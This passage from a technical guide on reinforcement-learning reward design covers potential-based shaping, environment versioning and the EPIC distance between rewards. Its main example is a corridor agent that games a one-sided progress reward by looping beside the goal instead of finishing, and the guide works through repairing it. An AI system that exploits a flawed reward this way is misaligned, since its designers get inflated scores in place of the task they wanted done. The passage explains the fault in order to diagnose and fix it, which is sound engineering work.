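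However, Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the potential difference because including it made learning unstable. The guarantee then no longer strictly holds, but the effect is probably small, because the leftover direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ is 1% of the potential at their γ of 0.99. The upright term had a weight of 1 as a potential and 5 as a direct reward, so the leftover was 1/500 of the direct reward. Even if the potential's weight were ten times its tuned value, the leftover would be 1/50 of the direct reward at its tuned weight. This may explain much of the robustness.

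Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form where possible, but note that most successful robotics projects have used direct rewards. A direct reward is simpler to program because it needs only the current state and no special rule for the end of an episode. The potential form saved little training time in this benchmark, and the size of its reward depends on the control rate, because a robot's state changes less between decisions when it makes more of them per second.

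If a team also wants the rewarded behaviour for its own sake, that preference belongs in the task reward, because a potential is designed not to change the best policy. A reward meant only to guide learning is safer as a potential. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with the direct height reward and 0.639 metres with the potential form, against a target of 0.6 metres, so the direct reward is the better choice if the robot has to fit under something.

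### Retraining and releasing the repaired reward

After repairing the reward, the designer should rerun all the scripts and unit tests, including the one that exposed the fault. If they pass, the designer should train a new agent from scratch, because the old agent's estimates still reflect the old incentive.

Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has learned to loop beside the corridor's goal under the one-sided reward, and its estimate for stepping back from cell 9 is about 4.97. The designer then switches to potential-based shaping with Φ = 0.1 × cell number and a potential of 0 in cell 10, so finishing from cell 9 now has a value of 0.1. Even if the learner's estimate for finishing were already correct, it would repeat the loop about 1,700 more times before its estimate for stepping back fell below 0.1. The estimates for cells 8 and 9 fall slowly because the learner updates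 each mostly from the other.

A new learner whose estimates all start at 0 would first reach the goal after about 20 steps on average, if it always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. Someone who kept training the old agent instead might conclude that the repair had failed. Programs that store past steps or rescale rewards by a running average also need to clear or recompute the stored steps or the average.

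One successful run is weak confirmation, since even the steadiest group of humanoid agents varied from run to run. In the 2026 study of automatically revised rewards, averages over three to five seeds differed by tens of percentage points on one task. Ten runs with the old reward and ten with the new one, using the same seeds and training budget, give a more reliable comparison. It is better to compare success rates than total reward, because a repair usually lowers the total by removing what the agent earned from the loop. If the task has no moment of success, the designer can compare the task reward alone, as was done for the humanoid.

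The designer should then release the environment under a new version number. The Farama Foundation did this with its MuJoCo robot tasks, whose names in code include the number, as in "Humanoid-v5". Version 5 corrected the bonus for healthy robots and also fixed a penalty for contact forces that had always been 0. Agents trained on versions 4 and 5 therefore learned from different rewards, and without the version number a reader could mistake the difference in scores for better learning.

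Version 5 also corrected the log of reward terms, which had sometimes listed the contact penalty as the control penalty. A designer who uses logged reward terms to judge a repair should check that each term is labeled correctly.

### Comparing two rewards without training

After rewriting a reward, a designer may want to check whether it still specifies the same task. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between rewards that can be computed without training an agent. Unlike simple subtraction, EPIC is unaffected by potential-based shaping, which can change every reward value without changing the best policy.

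EPIC first converts each reward r into a standard form. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it as

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential-based term cancels out of this expression. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

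The table compares several rewards with the corridor's task reward, using γ = 0.99 and treating every pair of cells as equally likely. The potential is 0.1 × cell number, except in cell 10, where it is 0.

| Task reward plus | EPIC distance | Best policy from cell 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | Finish |
| The same potential without γ | 0.005 | Finish |
| Twice that potential without γ | 0.010 | Hover |
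| One-sided progress reward of 0.1 | 0.050 | Hover |
| 0.02 for every step | 0 | Hover |

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other. In the corridor, that limit must be very loose, because the agent may never finish even when the distance is only 0.01. EPIC is therefore more useful for checking whether a rewrite changed anything than for judging whether a change is small enough to ignore.

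The last row shows a more serious gap, which is that EPIC ignores changes of scale and constants added to every reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes these changes as preserving the best policy. But in a task that ends, such as the corridor, a positive constant rewards the agent for every extra step and can make hovering the best policy. The waiting script is therefore still needed when the EPIC distance is 0.

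EPIC also compares rewards on pairs of states that no single move connects, such as cells 2 and 9. A reward written as a formula still returns a value for such a pair, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate there because its training data included no such pairs.

### One corridor repair from start to finish

Suppose the logged return in the corridor rises while the success rate falls. Episodes run to the 100-step limit, and the agent gets within one cell of the goal. The progress term totals 5.4 per episode, over its limit of 1.0.

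The script that makes one extra loop beside the goal has a return of 1.94, compared with 1.87 for the direct script, so looping increases the return. The unit tests pass because the program gives 0.1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, as its author intended, so the fault is in the reward formula, not the code.

The designer replaces the progress reward with the potential-based version above. The program reads γ from the learner's settings so both use the same value. The learner bootstraps at the time limit, so the program leaves the final state's potential unchanged.

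The tests need new expected values. The first step after any reset should now earn 0.099, pushing against the wall in cell 0 should earn 0, and entering cell 10 should earn 0.1 in total. On a direct walk, the discounted auxiliary rewards should add up to 0. The direct script now gets a return of 0.914 and the script with the extra round gets 0.895, so the loop no longer increases the return. The EPIC distance between the repaired reward and the bare task reward is 0.

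The designer then deletes the old estimates and stored steps and trains ten new agents with different seeds. With exploration switched off, each trained agent should reach the goal in ten steps. The designer also trains ten agents on the task reward alone to check whether the shaping is still useful. These agents should also learn to reach the goal, but take longer to find it for the first time. If the shaped agents fail even though every script passes, the designer should look for the problem in the learning algorithm before changing the reward again.

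If they succeed, the designer releases the environment as version 1, with a note on what changed, and keeps version 0 available so others can reproduce the loop.
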